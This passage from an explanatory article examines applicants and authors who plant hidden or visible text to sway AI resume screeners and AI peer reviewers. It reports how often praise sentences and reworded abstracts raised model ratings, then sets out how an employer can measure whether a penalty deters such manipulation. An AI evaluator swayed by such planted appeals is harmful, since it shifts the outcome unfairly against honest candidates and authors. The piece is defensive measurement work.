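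A looser rule didn't lead to better compliance. Among reviewers under the permissive rule, 36.5 percent admitted at least one use that it forbade. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. A harsher penalty does little to deter someone who doesn't realize they are breaking a rule, but a clearer announcement might help.

Asking authors for a promise isn't enough either. NeurIPS required authors submitting to its 2026 position paper track to attest that their papers were substantially written by people, and threatened to reject all of an offender's submissions to the track. The organizers still had to deal with AI-generated papers.

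### Switching to other methods

Someone who stops hiding text may switch to a tactic that is harder to detect or punish, such as adding a sentence of praise to a resume in ordinary black type. When Baxi and colleagues added one to the resume of one of ten equally qualified candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up in 86 percent of trials, compared with only 7 percent for GPT-4o mini.

A more effective alternative for scientists is to have AI reword their abstracts without changing the science. Gal (2026) tested this in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. The strongest version raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 0.88. When the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejection, the rewording succeeded more than half the time. Rewording takes about five minutes and costs about a dollar per paper, and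 it is hard to tell apart from ordinary editing.

An evaluator that counts only hidden text will therefore overestimate what its penalty has achieved. Suppose 100 applicants each gain ten percentage points by hiding text. After the employer announces a penalty, 20 keep hiding text, 50 switch to visible praise that gains them four points each, and 30 stop. The use of hidden text has fallen by 80 percent, but the total unearned advantage has fallen by only 60 percent, from 1,000 points to 400.

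An employer may still benefit from that switch. A recruiter can see a visible boast and discount it, and an interviewer can ask about it. Other applicants can copy it, which reduces the advantage. A conference gains less when authors switch from hidden prompts to optimized abstracts, because human reviewers won't notice anything odd.

### How to measure deterrence

Before announcing the policy, an employer should collect a baseline by running its detector for about three months, removing any hidden text but penalizing nobody. If 1 percent of applicants hide text, the employer needs about 4,700 applicants before the announcement and 4,700 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 0.5 percent. For the same chance of detecting a fall to 0.8 percent, it needs about 35,000 in each period.

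The employer should then put the notice on a random half of its job postings and add it to the rest three months later. Everyone applying for the same job sees the same rule. A passing fad for hidden text would affect both halves equally, so the difference between them shows the notice's effect. The employer needs many postings because people who apply for the same job tend to be alike. It should also watch for applicants who avoid the postings with the notice and send their hidden text to the others, which would make the notice look more effective than it is. A large employer could add a third group of postings that state the rule without a penalty, and remove any hidden text without penalizing the applicant. That would separate respect for the rule from fear of punishment, which the ICML experiment couldn't do.

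Both before and after the announcement, someone should check a random sample of the resumes that the detector did not flag. Finding nothing in 3,000 files would make it unlikely that more than 0.1 percent of the unflagged resumes contain hidden text. Checking that many by hand would take 500 hours at ten minutes per file, so most employers would do better to run a second detector on the sample and hand-check only the resumes it flags. The checker should also count visible sentences that seem to be written for an AI.

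| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flags fall only where the notice appears, and the checks find no increase in missed text | The notice deters people | Keep the penalty as it is |
| Flags fall equally in both halves | A fad has passed, or word of the policy has spread | Don't credit the notice yet |
| Flags fall, but the checks find more missed text | Applicants are hiding text better | Improve the detector |
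| Flags fall, and visible appeals to AI increase | Applicants have switched methods | Change how the AI scores such text |
| Flags don't fall | Applicants haven't read the notice, don't believe it or think the risk is worth taking | Make the notice clearer before raising the penalty |
| Total applications fall by much more than the number of attempts | The notice is scaring off honest people | Soften the wording or the penalty |

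The employer should also record how many flags it overturns after a person has checked the file and heard the applicant. The percentage overturned can mislead because it rises when fewer people attempt manipulation. Suppose the detector catches 80 percent of attempts and wrongly flags 25 honest people in every 10,000 applicants. With 100 attempts, it makes 80 correct flags and 25 false ones, so the employer overturns 24 percent. If the notice cuts attempts to 20, there are 16 correct flags and still 25 false ones, so the employer overturns 61 percent. The detector is no worse, and the higher percentage is a sign that the policy is working. A rise in the number of overturned flags, from 25 to 60 for example, would mean that something had changed in the detector or the files.

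The last measurement takes longer. During the baseline period, the employer will hire some applicants whose hidden text it removed. After a year, it can compare them with colleagues who had similar application scores, using ratings from managers who don't know who hid text. If the two groups perform equally well, an attempt is a poor predictor of job performance, and the employer can justify its penalty only as a deterrent. If the people who hid text perform worse or break more rules at work, the employer has grounds for counting an attempt against similar applicants.

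Few employers could do this alone, because one with 100,000 applicants and 1,000 hires a year would hire only about ten people who had hidden text. A software company would have to combine results from many clients. The difference may also be small. In a master's thesis at Auburn University, Liu found that applicants who had cheated on an exam early in hiring were no more likely than the others to fake a later personality test, and that both groups responded similarly to a warning. If hidden text is similar, people who tried it when nobody seemed to be checking may behave as well as anyone else in a job where their work is checked.
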